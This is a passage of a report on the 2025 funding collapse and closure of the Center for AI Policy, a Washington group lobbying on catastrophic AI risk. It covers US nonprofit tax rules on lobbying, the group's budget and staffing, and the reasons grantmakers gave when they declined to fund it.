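# Funding Strains and Closures among Washington Groups Warning of Catastrophic AI Risk in 2025

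## The groups, their donors and the tax rules between them

In 2025 a handful of small nonprofits in Washington were trying to persuade Congress to pass laws against the worst things artificial intelligence might do, such as helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction or escaping human control. Most of their money came from a few donors. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which had lobbied for a licensing system for the most powerful AI models, ran out of money in May and stopped work. Other groups carried on, and some grew. Both CAIP and the donors contributed to this difference, but their roles are hard to understand without the US tax rules on who can pay for lobbying and on what terms.

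### What the groups do

A catastrophic-risk advocacy group is a nonprofit that tries to persuade policymakers to act against AI harms as severe as mass death or loss of human control. Besides CAIP, the groups active in 2025 included the AI Policy Network, Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and PauseAI US, which campaigns for a treaty against building AI that surpasses people until someone knows how to keep it safe. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a borderline case because its staff also work on jobs and online safety.

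These groups mainly produce contact with Congress. A legislator's aide may cover technology alongside health care, energy and banking, and has very little time for any one proposal, so a group that wants a hearing has to keep coming back. A congressional channel is a regular way of reaching Congress, such as meetings with aides, briefings on Capitol Hill, help with drafting bills, or visits by constituents to their own representative. It lapses when a group can no longer pay someone to maintain it.

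Other kinds of organisation also work on the subject. A research institute publishes analysis and may never ask anyone to vote for anything. A fellowship programme, such as the Horizon Institute for Public Service's, places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices and agencies, where they work for the office and not for the programme's donors. A company lobby holds meetings and drafts amendments much as an advocacy group does, but on behalf of a firm with money at stake. The firm's revenue funds that work, while an advocacy group has to ask its donors for money again every year or so.

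### Two kinds of nonprofit

Most American charities are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Donors can deduct gifts to these charities from their taxable income, and the charities may do only limited lobbying. Under the general rule, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) states loosely, a charity risks losing its exemption if attempts to influence legislation form a "substantial part" of its activities.

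Under the tax rules, a charity lobbies when it contacts legislators or their staff to propose, support or oppose legislation (direct lobbying), or when it urges the public to do so (grassroots lobbying). Educational meetings and materials do not count, and neither does pressure on executive agencies. A meeting to explain to a Senate aide how AI companies test their models is educational, but it becomes lobbying if the visitor asks for the senator to co-sponsor a bill. The Lobbying Disclosure Act, under which lobbyists file public reports, defines lobbying differently, so a group's disclosure filings may not match its tax return.

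"Substantial" has no fixed number attached, but a charity can opt for a numerical test by filing a one-page form. The scale in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* starts at 20% of the first $500,000 of the charity's spending on its exempt purposes. It falls to 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the $500,000 after that and 5% of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million. Grassroots lobbying may take up no more than a quarter of the allowance, as Political Law Briefing (2026) explains. Worked through for four sizes of charity, the limits come out like this:

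| Yearly spending | Lobbying allowance | Share of spending | Grassroots part, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% | $25,000 |
| $1.6 million | $230,000 | 14% | $57,500 |
| $5 million | $400,000 | 8% | $100,000 |
| $17 million | $1 million | 6% | $250,000 |

A charity that exceeds its lobbying limit in a year pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that lobbies too much over a four-year period may lose its tax exemption. A limit of $230,000 is ample for a research institute that occasionally visits Congress. It would constrain a group that exists to get bills passed, because at that size the group would have to spend about six dollars on other work for every dollar of lobbying.

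CAIP was a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, so the limit on lobbying did not apply to it. The IRS allows such an organisation to make lobbying on matters germane to its programmes its "sole or primary activity". It may also do some election work, as long as that is not its main activity, although the IRS warns that political spending may be taxable. A 501(c)(3) may not take part in election campaigns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025).

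The drawback of a 501(c)(4) is that donors generally cannot deduct their gifts as charitable contributions, according to the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*. By law, a charity that loses its exemption through heavy lobbying cannot then become a 501(c)(4). Founders who expect to lobby a great deal therefore set up a 501(c)(4) from the outset or run two linked organisations. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity, has its Action Fund for lobbying.

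### A gift of $100,000

Suppose an unmarried donor has a taxable income of $1 million in 2025 and wants to give $100,000. The top federal rate that year was 37%, according to the IRS (2024). It applied to a single person's income above $626,350, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Annual inflation adjustments announced for tax year 2025*. The whole gift therefore comes out of income taxed at 37%.

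The IRS's *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions* limits the deduction for gifts made in 2025 to people who itemise, which means listing their deductions one by one instead of taking the flat standard deduction. This example assumes the donor already does. The deduction is also usually capped at 60% of adjusted gross income, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office within the IRS that helps taxpayers. For this donor, that cap is far above $100,000.

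If the donor gives to a 501(c)(3), the federal tax bill falls by $37,000 and the gift costs $63,000. If the donor gives to a 501(c)(4), the tax bill does not move and the gift costs the full $100,000. Each group receives the same cheque, but the gift to the lobbying group costs the donor 59% more. (This leaves out state income tax. It also depends on the donor having other deductions to itemise: with none, the charitable gift would merely replace a standard deduction of around $15,000, and the saving would shrink to about $31,000.)

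Most taxpayers get no tax benefit from charitable gifts, according to the legal publisher Nolo, so a $100 gift costs them $100 whether it goes to a charity or a 501(c)(4) group. The tax disadvantage of giving to a 501(c)(4) falls on rich donors, who provided most of the advocacy groups' money in 2025. Rules that took effect in 2026 change this slightly. People who do not itemise can deduct up to $1,000 in cash gifts to qualifying charities, and those who do can deduct only the part of their charitable giving above 0.5% of adjusted gross income.

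### Foundations, donor-advised funds and employers

Donors put much of today's philanthropic money into foundations or funds years ago and took the deduction then, so the comparison of $63,000 with $100,000 does not apply to it. Donors are instead constrained by what that money may now pay for.

A private foundation owes a penalty tax if it spends money on lobbying, according to the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures*. It owes the same tax on a grant to a 501(c)(4) unless it exercises "expenditure responsibility". Under the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, this means the foundation must look into the grantee beforehand, collect reports on how the grantee spends the money, and report the grant to the IRS. It must also obtain a signed commitment that the grantee will use none of the money to influence legislation. A foundation can therefore fund a 501(c)(4)'s study of AI and biological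 weapons, but not the hours its staff spend asking legislators to support a bill. Such lobbying is the main reason for setting up a 501(c)(4).

Donor-advised funds work similarly. A donor gives money to a sponsoring charity, which keeps it in a separate account and, as the IRS explains, then has legal control of it. The donor can only advise on where it goes. According to the Treasury's summary of the law in the Federal Register (2023), the sponsor owes a 20% tax if it pays money from the account to an organisation that is not a charity, unless the purpose is charitable and the sponsor takes on expenditure responsibility. Some sponsors do not make such grants. Fidelity Charitable's *Recommending a grant* excludes non-charitable organisations as recipients and lobbying as a purpose, so an account holder there could not use the account to support CAIP.

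The Treasury proposed tightening these rules in 2023. Its draft would prohibit using donor-advised fund grants for lobbying, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Proposed IRS regulations of donor advised funds fall short critics say* described as perhaps the most notable provision. The draft was still not final in May 2026, according to the Council on Foundations' *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966* (2026), so it could have affected events in 2025 only by making cautious sponsors more cautious.

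Employer matching matters because so many people who worry about AI work for technology companies. Microsoft matches up to $15,000 per employee per year, counting gifts and volunteer time together, for 501(c)(3) charities and their foreign equivalents, according to its *CY25 Max the Match*. An employee in the top tax bracket who gives $15,000 to a charity can deliver $30,000 to it at a personal cost of $9,450, or about 32 cents per dollar received. Giving to a 501(c)(4) costs the same employee a full dollar per dollar received.

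### Who had the money

The largest adviser to donors on AI safety was Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of the grants it recommended came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Another grant programme, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), is financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Several recommenders assess the applicants separately, and SFF combines their judgements into a set of proposed grants. By 2025, SFF had supported several 501(c)(4)s, including CAIP.

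Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, runs pooled funds, and publishes only some of its grants. The Long-Term Future Fund collects gifts from many donors, and a small team of managers distributes them, often to individuals and young projects. Macroscopic Ventures, formerly Polaris Ventures, makes both grants and investments with AI risk in mind. The Future of Life Institute makes grants to other groups, but it also lobbies Congress itself and has its own 501(c)(4). It received a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Tallinn co-founded the institute, so the funders listed here are not all independent of one another.

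Several of these organisations recommend grants without paying for them. Open Philanthropy's staff would read a proposal, question the applicants and write up the case for a grant, and the donor would then decide whether to fund it. People in the field often shortened this to "Open Philanthropy funds X", which caused little confusion for years because Good Ventures accepted nearly everything Open Philanthropy recommended. By 2025, however, Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, and Open Philanthropy took such proposals to other donors.

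A group could therefore fail to get a grant because the adviser thought little of it, or because the adviser liked it but no donor agreed to pay, and outsiders can't tell which happened. The donor's legal form also matters. A private foundation must get the promise not to lobby from a 501(c)(4), while a rich individual writing a personal cheque doesn't need it but gets no tax deduction.

### Washington in early 2025

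Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day. The new administration treated AI regulation mostly as a handicap in a race with China. In May, the month CAIP ran out of money, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the provision to fit the Senate's budget rules, making a $500 million AI infrastructure fund available only to states that held off regulating AI for a decade. The Texas Tribune reported in June that ARI was lobbying members of Congress against the measure and that another nonprofit, the Alliance for Secure AI, was preparing advertisements aimed at conservative viewers in Washington.

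## How the Center for AI Policy ran out of money

In May 2025, CAIP had enough cash to pay its staff until about the end of the month, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in a public appeal to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good. He warned that the group would have to close within 30 days unless readers funded it. They gave too little, and it closed roughly on that schedule.

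### From four volunteers to a staff of ten

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had any political experience. Its launch announcement listed Thomas Larsen as chief executive, Green-Lowe as legislative director and Jakub Kraus as chief operating officer. The founders wanted the government to have a "stop button" for AI. They proposed a federal authority that would license the most advanced systems, monitor the hardware they run on, and could halt development in an emergency. The founders thought many other organisations were building up influence to use later. They planned for CAIP to write bills and lobby for them immediately, and to tell policymakers openly that it was acting because of the risk of human extinction.

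Lightspeed Grants, a programme that made quick grants, and some private donors paid for the launch of the Center for AI Policy. The founders already called the group "funding constrained" and could not say how many people they would be able to hire. In an early appeal on Manifund, a website where projects ask for donations, the group reported spending its first money on hires, lobbyists and lawyers. It had also applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

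Green-Lowe recalled that CAIP made its first few professional hires in the winter of 2023 and that much of the volunteer team left soon afterwards for other projects. One colleague who left in February 2024 also assessed applications for the Long-Term Future Fund, so at least one possible funder had an assessor who had worked with CAIP.

Larsen left that spring, less than a year after co-founding the group. His successor understood that Larsen had found political change harder than expected. Larsen also thought CAIP was too weak to succeed before companies built AI far more capable than people, which he expected to happen soon, and he preferred research and forecasting to the group's daily work. He did not give up on lobbying, though, and went on to guide policy and legislative strategy at the AI Policy Network, according to AIPN's own fundraising page. His reasons for leaving therefore seem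 to have had at least as much to do with CAIP, or his job there, as with the prospects of lobbying in general.

Green-Lowe, a former product-safety lawyer and data scientist, took over with no formal experience of running an organisation. He kept his old job of drafting the group's bill and reviewing other people's bills, while managing and recruiting staff. He also wrote all the funding applications until CAIP hired a director of development in October 2024.

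The people who understood AI risk best tended to be philosophers and computer scientists, who rarely knew how to lobby, so CAIP hired experts in both AI risk and lobbying and had them teach each other. Brian Waldrip had been legislative director to a Republican congressman, and Kate Forscey had advised a Democratic congresswoman on technology. Mark Reddish came from a trade association for emergency-call services. Green-Lowe credited all three with at least a decade on Capitol Hill, although the jobs he listed for Reddish were with the association and federal agencies. Marc Ross, who ran communications, had advised John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign.

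CAIP averaged about six full-time equivalents over its life, and for most of the first year it had five employees or fewer. The team reached its full size of ten in January 2025 and stayed at that size for only about five months before CAIP closed.

### One month of cash

The Center needed at least $1.6 million a year, or about $133,000 a month, to keep its team together. About 3% of this went to events, 2% to office space and 2% to other administration. Almost all the rest, close to $1.5 million, went to salaries and health insurance.

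CAIP held about $150,000 to cover these costs. If that was its balance at the start of May, it could operate for just under five weeks. Paying everyone for May would leave about $17,000, which Green-Lowe had set aside for unused holiday, unforeseen bills and the operations manager's work on an orderly shutdown.

The group had never built up much of a reserve, and donors had paid for its work more or less as it happened. A budget of $1.6 million for ten people comes to $160,000 per person, including overheads. At that rate, six people would cost about $1.9 million over two years, which is consistent with the roughly $2 million that CAIP's leadership later gave as the cost of the whole venture.

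An obvious response would have been to shrink. Green-Lowe had considered several ways of doing so and rejected them all. CAIP had two lobbyists for 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and losing one would mean giving up regular meetings with important offices. The lobbyists in turn depended on the rest of the staff:

- a policy expert and a technical expert, to answer questions about the proposals;
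- an organiser to recruit members of the public, and another to deal with trade associations, companies and other interest groups;
- a communications director;
- someone to run the organisation and someone to keep its books.

When CAIP had tried doing without some of these people, congressional offices asked which part of the public it represented and whom it had consulted about its bill, and it lost credibility when nobody had a good answer. Green-Lowe was willing to lose a part-time junior research fellow, but that would have saved little. He thought cutting the fundraiser was short-sighted, since a professional fundraiser usually brings in more than the job costs.

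He saw no room to cut pay either, because salaries were already well below the market rate for experienced people in Washington. When CAIP offered even less in 2024, the applicants tended to have "serious and obvious problems". Cutting all non-staff expenses would have saved about $9,000 a month.

By May, CAIP could not have cut enough to survive and still have a working lobby, so the argument about roles hardly mattered. The next substantial payment it could hope for was from SFF, in September or October. To make $150,000 last until the end of September, it would have had to spend no more than $30,000 a month, enough to pay for about two of its ten people.

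An earlier cut could have worked. If CAIP had gone back to five people at the beginning of January, with the same income and no severance costs, it would have had about $417,000 at the start of May, enough to keep five people until early November. It had operated at that size before, although with the gaps Green-Lowe described. But CAIP would have had to foresee its funders' refusals, which took the staff by surprise, and Open Philanthropy did not make its refusal final until about March or April. Halving the team at the start of April would have carried CAIP only to early August, a month or two short of any SFF payment.

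### From half-hour calls to refusals

CAIP had grown to ten people because money had been easy to raise. In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a single half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that finding and recruiting a new employee took about 80 hours, while raising that person's pay for a year took about an hour. He hired as fast as he could find suitable people, and he considered the team modest for the money that seemed available.

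CAIP's income fell by more than half in 2025. Green-Lowe gave no annual totals, but CAIP's reliance on a few large gifts helps explain how income could fall so fast. Sixteen donors giving $100,000 each would have covered the entire budget, so losing a handful of them could cost CAIP several hundred thousand dollars. None of its donors had promised to give again, and by May it had no guaranteed income.

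The Center for AI Policy's *Support CAIP's advocacy work in 2025*, an appeal on Manifund from late 2024, named "mid-level and major donors" as the group's primary funders and mentioned a recent grant from SFF. The new director of development was working on a plan to broaden this base over the following year, but CAIP had only about five months left. With 11 days to go, the appeal was still $20,000 short of its minimum. That was a small sum for a group whose donors were writing six-figure cheques, which suggests that CAIP had few other supporters.

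Green-Lowe attributed the change to CAIP's reputation, which he said had "quietly plummeted" among AI safety funders. He listed eight funders that had turned CAIP down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund. Their letters gave mostly general reasons, and people in the field still disagree about why they declined.

### Five remaining prospects

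When Green-Lowe wrote his appeal, he could name five possible sources of substantial money before the end of 2025:

| Source | Obstacle | Earliest likely date |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Extremely competitive grants | Decision in June |
| SFF | Had announced limits on its grants to 501(c)(4)s | Payment in September or October |
| Siegel Foundation | Had not yet agreed to accept an application | Towards the end of 2025 |
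| A private donor | Had pledged money to a linked 501(c)(3) still waiting for IRS approval | Unknown |
| Manifund appeal | Competed with dozens of other projects | Unknown |

The Future of Life Institute would announce its decision after CAIP's cash ran out, and money from SFF or the Siegel Foundation would arrive months after that. Even if all five funders gave close to the most CAIP could reasonably hope for, the total would barely cover 2025 and leave nothing for the start of 2026.

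Two of the obstacles came directly from CAIP's tax status. SFF was restricting what it gave to 501(c)(4)s, and the private donor was waiting for the companion charity that CAIP was trying to set up. Green-Lowe did not know when the IRS would finish its review. CAIP's staff thought that about 40% of their work would qualify for charitable funding, or about $640,000 a year at the current budget. If the charity had existed a year earlier, CAIP could have sought deductible gifts and foundation grants for that part of its work.

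An SFF grant might also have come as a matching pledge, which would have been little use to CAIP because it needed money that did not depend on other donors giving first. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the programme introduced these pledges that year, promising money in proportion to what a group raised elsewhere. Applicants who agreed to take some or all of their funding this way received a boost to their evaluations.

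The Manifund appeal was the only one of the five that ordinary readers could contribute to. The Center for AI Policy's *Support CAIP's 3-month project on reducing chem-bio AI risk* proposed to build a coalition around the danger of AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons and to press for bipartisan federal policies against it. The appeal sought between $50,000, about 11 days of CAIP's running costs, and $400,000, the entire organisation's budget for three months. Manifund is a charity with a limited allowance for grants to 501(c)(4)s. Its staff were willing to commit at least $50,000 of that allowance if donors gave enough, but were unsure whether they could pass on the full $400,000.

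Individual donors also had trouble coordinating in time. One reader decided overnight to give $10,000, which would fund CAIP for a little over two days. Another was unwilling to give alone, because the money would achieve little if the group closed anyway, but offered to join a pact in which nobody paid until pledges reached a useful total. Manifund's minimum worked somewhat like this, but was far too low to save the organisation. A larger pact might have drawn in more people, but with a month's cash left, there was hardly time to arrange one.

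### Mistakes that staff admitted

In his appeal, Green-Lowe denied that the crisis came from "a budgeting or planning failure". A former research fellow on CAIP's policy team was more critical of the group in September 2025. The fellow had expected to find that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but gave more weight to CAIP's mistakes after several people familiar with the funders put most of the blame on the group.

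The main admitted mistake was hiring too quickly. Some employees did not suit their jobs, and the team lacked important skills, including technical expertise. CAIP reorganised, which helped in some ways but left several people in roles that did not match their backgrounds. The fellow still had some sympathy for the decision to grow, because lobbying needs a wider mix of skills than research does, and it would have been hard to predict that donors who gave eagerly in 2024 would refuse a year later.

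Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the group's mission. The fellow attributed this to the lack of a clear direction and said it contributed to two founding members leaving early. One person who left had become less hopeful about passing major legislation within a few years, was unenthusiastic about the team, and felt unsuited to advocacy. The fellow conceded that a funder could reasonably have counted such departures against CAIP.

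Another regret was that CAIP had spent too little time explaining itself to effective altruists and others already worried about AI. Outsiders who looked it up after the May appeal found few of its staff on the forum where it was asking for money. Earlier contact might have attracted some individual donors and revealed doubts about the group while there was still time to answer them.

These admissions weaken Green-Lowe's claim about planning but don't quite refute it. He sized the team to the funding that seemed available, which was defensible at the time. But he took on a payroll of about $1.5 million a year without any commitments from donors and with only a small reserve. The hiring mistakes made this worse because CAIP was spending scarce cash on some people who were in the wrong jobs.

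### What closing meant

In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the last issue of CAIP's newsletter, Jakub Kraus told subscribers that the group was "shuttering operations due to a lack of funding". He described it as essentially closed for the foreseeable future, though he thought it might still support some small projects and that new donations could revive it. The AI newsletter Transformer reported the closure in one line of its issue *The moratorium fight continues*, directly below news of the Alliance for Secure AI's official launch.

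In CAIP's last normal week, one staff member finished an estimate of what its model bill would cost government and business, and another published an article calling on AI companies to adopt shared testing methods. Kraus hoped to keep writing a similar newsletter in his own time.

Some CAIP employees began looking for other work in May, with Green-Lowe's encouragement, and by June CAIP could no longer pay any of its staff. The corporation and its website continued to exist, and Green-Lowe offered to return full-time if someone provided enough money. CAIP could therefore reopen without forming a new legal entity, but it would need a new team, and the new lobbyists would have to get to know congressional offices.

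There is no sign that the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had resumed work by August 2026. Its website still had a donation page then, where the group described its advocacy in the present tense and asked for help to continue it. The page is evidence of little more than someone maintaining the site, or at least paying for it.

No direct successor seems to have emerged either. The former research fellow had called for a "CAIP 2.0" that would lobby openly about catastrophic risk, and had compiled internal documents for anyone willing to start one. Several people were enthusiastic. Larsen's new employer does similar work, but it began lobbying Congress in early 2024, when CAIP was still growing.

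### How far to trust the insiders

Green-Lowe and the research fellow both worked for CAIP, and Green-Lowe described its finances while asking for money. His appeal was the first post in the series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, where he called it "partly a fundraiser" and mostly a first-hand account of the group's work.

Green-Lowe's accounts are reliable on dates, sums and the order of events. As executive director, he would have known the payroll and the bank balance, and a false figure would have risked exposure when the group filed its tax return. He also correctly predicted that CAIP would run out of money at the end of May. His disclosures about the fallen reputation, the early resignations and his own inexperience as a manager are easier to believe because they were likely to put donors off.

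The fellow had read Green-Lowe's posts and took many of the same facts from them, so the later account only partly corroborates the earlier one. Green-Lowe also listed Manifund among the funders that had turned CAIP down, but Manifund's staff replied that they had not spoken with CAIP before and were generally happy to pass on grants to it. He may have been thinking of the disappointing results of earlier appeals on Manifund's site.

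Neither writer could establish how much good CAIP did. Green-Lowe credited its work with reporters for a shift in press coverage, from treating AI safety groups as a billionaires' pet project to taking their proposals seriously. The fellow at first agreed, but then found it fairly convincing that critical journalists had turned their attention to the AI industry once it became clear that the industry had more influence over policy than the safety groups did. The fellow said nobody really knew whether CAIP's work had made any difference.

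The fellow and Green-Lowe were no better able to explain the donors' decisions. The fellow had taken little part in fundraising and relied on what others said about it. Green-Lowe had dealt with the funders himself, but after months of calls and emails he still did not know what standard they had applied.

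## What grantmakers said when they declined

Green-Lowe finished his series of posts in June 2025 by publishing the emails in which funders turned CAIP down. A week earlier he had sent a draft to the five largest institutional funders, and several people there corrected factual errors. He said none of the corrections affected his main complaint, that funders judged applications informally and by no stated standard.

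### Five replies

| Funder | What CAIP received | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Email, spring 2025 | Impact below its bar for 501(c)(4)s; doubts about political skill |
| Longview Philanthropy | Email | Better opportunities than its donors could fund |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Form letter, March 2024; conversations with managers | None in the letter; in conversation, doubts about advocacy and about CAIP's message |
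| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Anonymous comments from recommenders | Stronger applicants |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Short email | None |

Open Philanthropy's email was the most detailed. Its staff praised CAIP's thinking on policy and its progress with policymakers and the press. But they judged that CAIP's counterfactual impact, the difference it made beyond what would have happened anyway, fell short of their "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4)s. They set that bar because such groups brought "heightened sensitivities" and because the tax rules made donors scarce. They also doubted CAIP's "political aptitudes". Its lobbying record was better than they had first thought, but not strong enough to persuade them.

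In the same email, the staff credited CAIP with developing detailed policies, educating policymakers to some extent and starting to build grassroots support. They noted that all of this "could be done at a standard nonprofit", presumably meaning a 501(c)(3). So the work Open Philanthropy valued most did not need CAIP's tax status, unlike the lobbying, which it valued least. Open Philanthropy might have viewed CAIP more favorably if the group's companion charity had been in place, though nobody there promised this.

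Longview told CAIP that it could not find donors for the group and that this would probably remain the case until the end of the year. It had completed several other grant investigations and spoken to its most reliable donors. It wrote that CAIP was "doing good work" and that it would be happy to consider recommending the group in future. Open Philanthropy's staff had decided against a recommendation, but it is unclear from Longview's email whether Longview's staff or its donors had turned CAIP down.

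The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) wrote in its form letter that it had too many applications to give feedback. Green-Lowe tried again a year later, but his email landed in a spam folder. He learned more from individual fund managers. The one who had worked at CAIP told him that political advocacy in general seemed unpromising and that CAIP was not getting the results he looked for. This manager repeatedly offered to write up his objections but never did. Another said he knew too little about CAIP to have a strong view.

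In April 2025 a different LTFF manager told Green-Lowe that CAIP seemed to be publicly conflating unreliable AI in critical systems with AI that deceives people and eradicates humanity. He feared that CAIP had given up clear messaging for political influence, or soon would. Green-Lowe cited three recent articles in which CAIP had written openly about existential risk, but the manager did not respond to them directly.

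This worry conflicted with Open Philanthropy's, and CAIP would have had trouble satisfying both funders. CAIP mentioned lesser risks to congressional aides partly to keep their attention. That is ordinary political skill, which Open Philanthropy found CAIP lacked, but the LTFF manager took it as a sign of compromise.

At SFF, which had supported CAIP before, one recommender said that more excellent US policy groups had applied than it could fund. Some thought that other organisations had done more to bring about "counterfactual policy changes", but did not name the changes. Another admitted that they were not a Washington insider and were "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". The president of Macroscopic Ventures wrote only that the firm had talked to some of its grantmaking advisers and decided against a grant.

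### How many separate judgements?

When CAIP appealed to the public in May 2025, one commenter argued that funders usually know more than outsiders and have strong incentives not to criticise a group publicly. If all the large funders have passed on a group, the commenter reasoned, an individual donor should suspect a good reason that nobody will state. The commenter also thought that funders who liked CAIP but found political grants awkward would have recommended it to less constrained donors, or said publicly that they had no serious objection.

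That argument is weaker if the refusals were not independent, and there are signs that they weren't. The SFF recommender deferred to people in Washington, and Macroscopic consulted advisers. Some of the other funders told Green-Lowe they had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor use of money. Few people know both Congress and AI risk, so a handful of unfavourable opinions could have reached several funders. If so, the eight refusals are much weaker evidence than eight independent judgments would be, though the opinions might still have been right.

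Vague refusals do not show that funders were hiding something about CAIP in particular, because other applicants had similar experiences. Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, complained that Open Philanthropy had engaged with it only to a limited extent and that it had missed the chance to answer the funder's doubts. A senior director at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, negotiated with Open Philanthropy for several weeks over a communications project and then received a refusal without a detailed explanation.

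Luke Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team and posts online as lukeprog. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), he wrote that his organisation declined the vast majority of the opportunities it saw, for a wide variety of reasons, and that most of the guesses he had seen about particular refusals were wrong. He wrote this before the CAIP decision, but his warning applies to several theories people later proposed about it.

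### Explanations with documents behind them

The simplest explanation is that CAIP was not very good at lobbying. Open Philanthropy nearly said this in writing, and CAIP's former research fellow gave the explanation more weight after talking to people who knew the funders. The hiring mistakes that staff admitted also support it. But the fellow reported that nobody consulted had called CAIP harmful on balance, and Green-Lowe could list bills that congressional offices had changed at CAIP's suggestion.

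Part of the disagreement was over how to judge a lobbying group's work. One major donor told Green-Lowe it had tried to estimate how much good a group's favoured laws would do if they passed, and then considered how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe could not see why this counted against CAIP, since its proposals were less likely to pass than other groups' but would do much more good if they did.

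Suppose a modest bill would do 1 unit of good and a group's lobbying raises its chance of passing by 5 percentage points, which adds 0.05 units. Lobbying for a licensing law that would do 100 units of good adds just as much if it raises the law's chance by 0.05 percentage points, a change too small for anyone to observe. A donor who rounds that change down to zero will find CAIP worthless, while one who accepts Green-Lowe's guess may find it the best grant available. The donor's method also favours bills that were going to pass anyway, because it measures how close a bill came to passing rather than how much the group helped.

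The most documented reason for declining was a shortage of grants. Open Philanthropy, Longview and an SFF recommender all told CAIP that there were more good groups than available grants, and the tax rules make this believable for a 501(c)(4). But any funder can politely give this reason to any applicant, and none of the three named a group it preferred or explained how it compared them.

If money was scarce, CAIP could have lost its funding without getting worse between 2024 and 2025, because more groups were competing and grantmakers may have raised their standards beyond what it could meet. Good Ventures announced in 2024 that it was leaving several smaller areas, which together made up less than 5% of its yearly grants. Open Philanthropy then warned that it would set a higher bar for any grant that might take up much of Good Ventures' limited attention. Lobbying grants could easily fit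 that description, although Open Philanthropy did not single them out. A higher bar would help explain why CAIP could not replace its earlier donors, but not why those donors left.

A third documented concern is that advocacy can backfire. In 2022 an LTFF manager had described four dangers in work with policymakers:

- pushing for policies that turn out to be harmful;
- making an issue partisan;
- giving officials the impression that people worried about the long-term future are incompetent or unpleasant to deal with;
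- occupying the field, so that better groups feel they must work through the existing one.

A critic replied that other people lobbying on a bill usually keep harmful ideas out of it. He also pointed out that Carrick Flynn had just run for Congress as a Democrat, with money from donors in the effective altruism movement, without making concern for the long-term future partisan. Flynn lost the primary, though, so Republicans never had to campaign against him. The LTFF manager largely agreed that most grants were unlikely to lead to harmful policies or partisanship, but thought that bad impressions and crowding were real dangers. She did not remember rejecting any policy project that had seemed to offer a huge benefit. Another participant who knew about the fund's decisions wrote that the fund probably turned down a policy grant if the expert it consulted took a negative view.

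CAIP's fellow accepted that the risk of polarisation justified a higher bar for advocacy than for research, but not one as high as funders had set. AI was becoming a political issue with or without safety groups, and CAIP had cultivated offices in both parties. The fellow also doubted the crowding argument. Representative Bill Foster came to CAIP's demonstration day and afterwards attended other groups' events on AI safety. The crowding argument predicts the opposite, though one congressman is thin evidence. Caution about advocacy probably raised the bar for every lobbying group, so it can't explain why CAIP in particular fell short. Open Philanthropy did not accuse CAIP of polarising anything.

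### Explanations that commenters guessed at

One commenter suspected that donors declined because co-founder Thomas Larsen had left in spring 2024. Larsen had good connections in AI safety, and donors may have trusted him more than CAIP. The timing fits, because a donor who gave once a year would have made the first decision after his departure in late 2024 or 2025. Green-Lowe at first called this a possible factor and argued that donors should not treat it as decisive. He later wrote that it was among the most important parts of the story. But none of the funders' replies he published mentioned Larsen. Open Philanthropy's staff had also come to think more highly of CAIP's lobbying as they learned more, so they were considering the group's work as well as its co-founder.

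Another theory is that hostile press frightened donors. A commenter who worked in government relations said an effective effort to tie advocacy groups to their funders had made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors, but did not know whether this had affected any of CAIP's donors. Open Philanthropy's phrase "heightened sensitivities" could refer to such concerns. Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures had mentioned anxiety about retribution for his national political work in 2024 as a drawback of giving, though he was not talking about CAIP.

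According to the fellow, press coverage was harshest when CAIP started, before donors made their large donations in 2024. Fear of the press might have kept some funders away from the beginning, but it doesn't explain the sudden drop in funding well.

Some commenters suspected that ties to AI companies had biased donors. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, a former leader of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president. The commenter who proposed this theory acknowledged that Jaan Tallinn was a counterexample, since he invested early in Anthropic and still financed CAIP through SFF. Karnofsky had left Open Philanthropy before it refused CAIP. Muehlhauser had written that AI companies were creating enormous risks and that groups his organisation supported regularly proposed rules that nearly all of those companies opposed.

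These replies don't rule out a subtler version of the theory. Someone who raised the issue on the fellow's post thought the leaders were sincere, but suggested that a funder with friends in the industry might hire people who already trusted the companies. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, but it would be hard for an outsider to test, and nobody offered evidence that it had happened in CAIP's case.

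### The backgrounds of the people deciding

Green-Lowe's own theory was that grantmakers preferred research because most of them had been researchers. He looked up the staff of the five large AI safety funders on LinkedIn and on their employers' sites. He counted people as advocacy experts if they had several years of full-time work in politics or government, including at least one job persuading people to adopt a political position. He counted unclear cases, and people with about two to four years in advocacy, as half an expert, and people with roughly a year of internships and side projects as 15% of one.

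His weights produce 19 researchers and 5 advocates like this:

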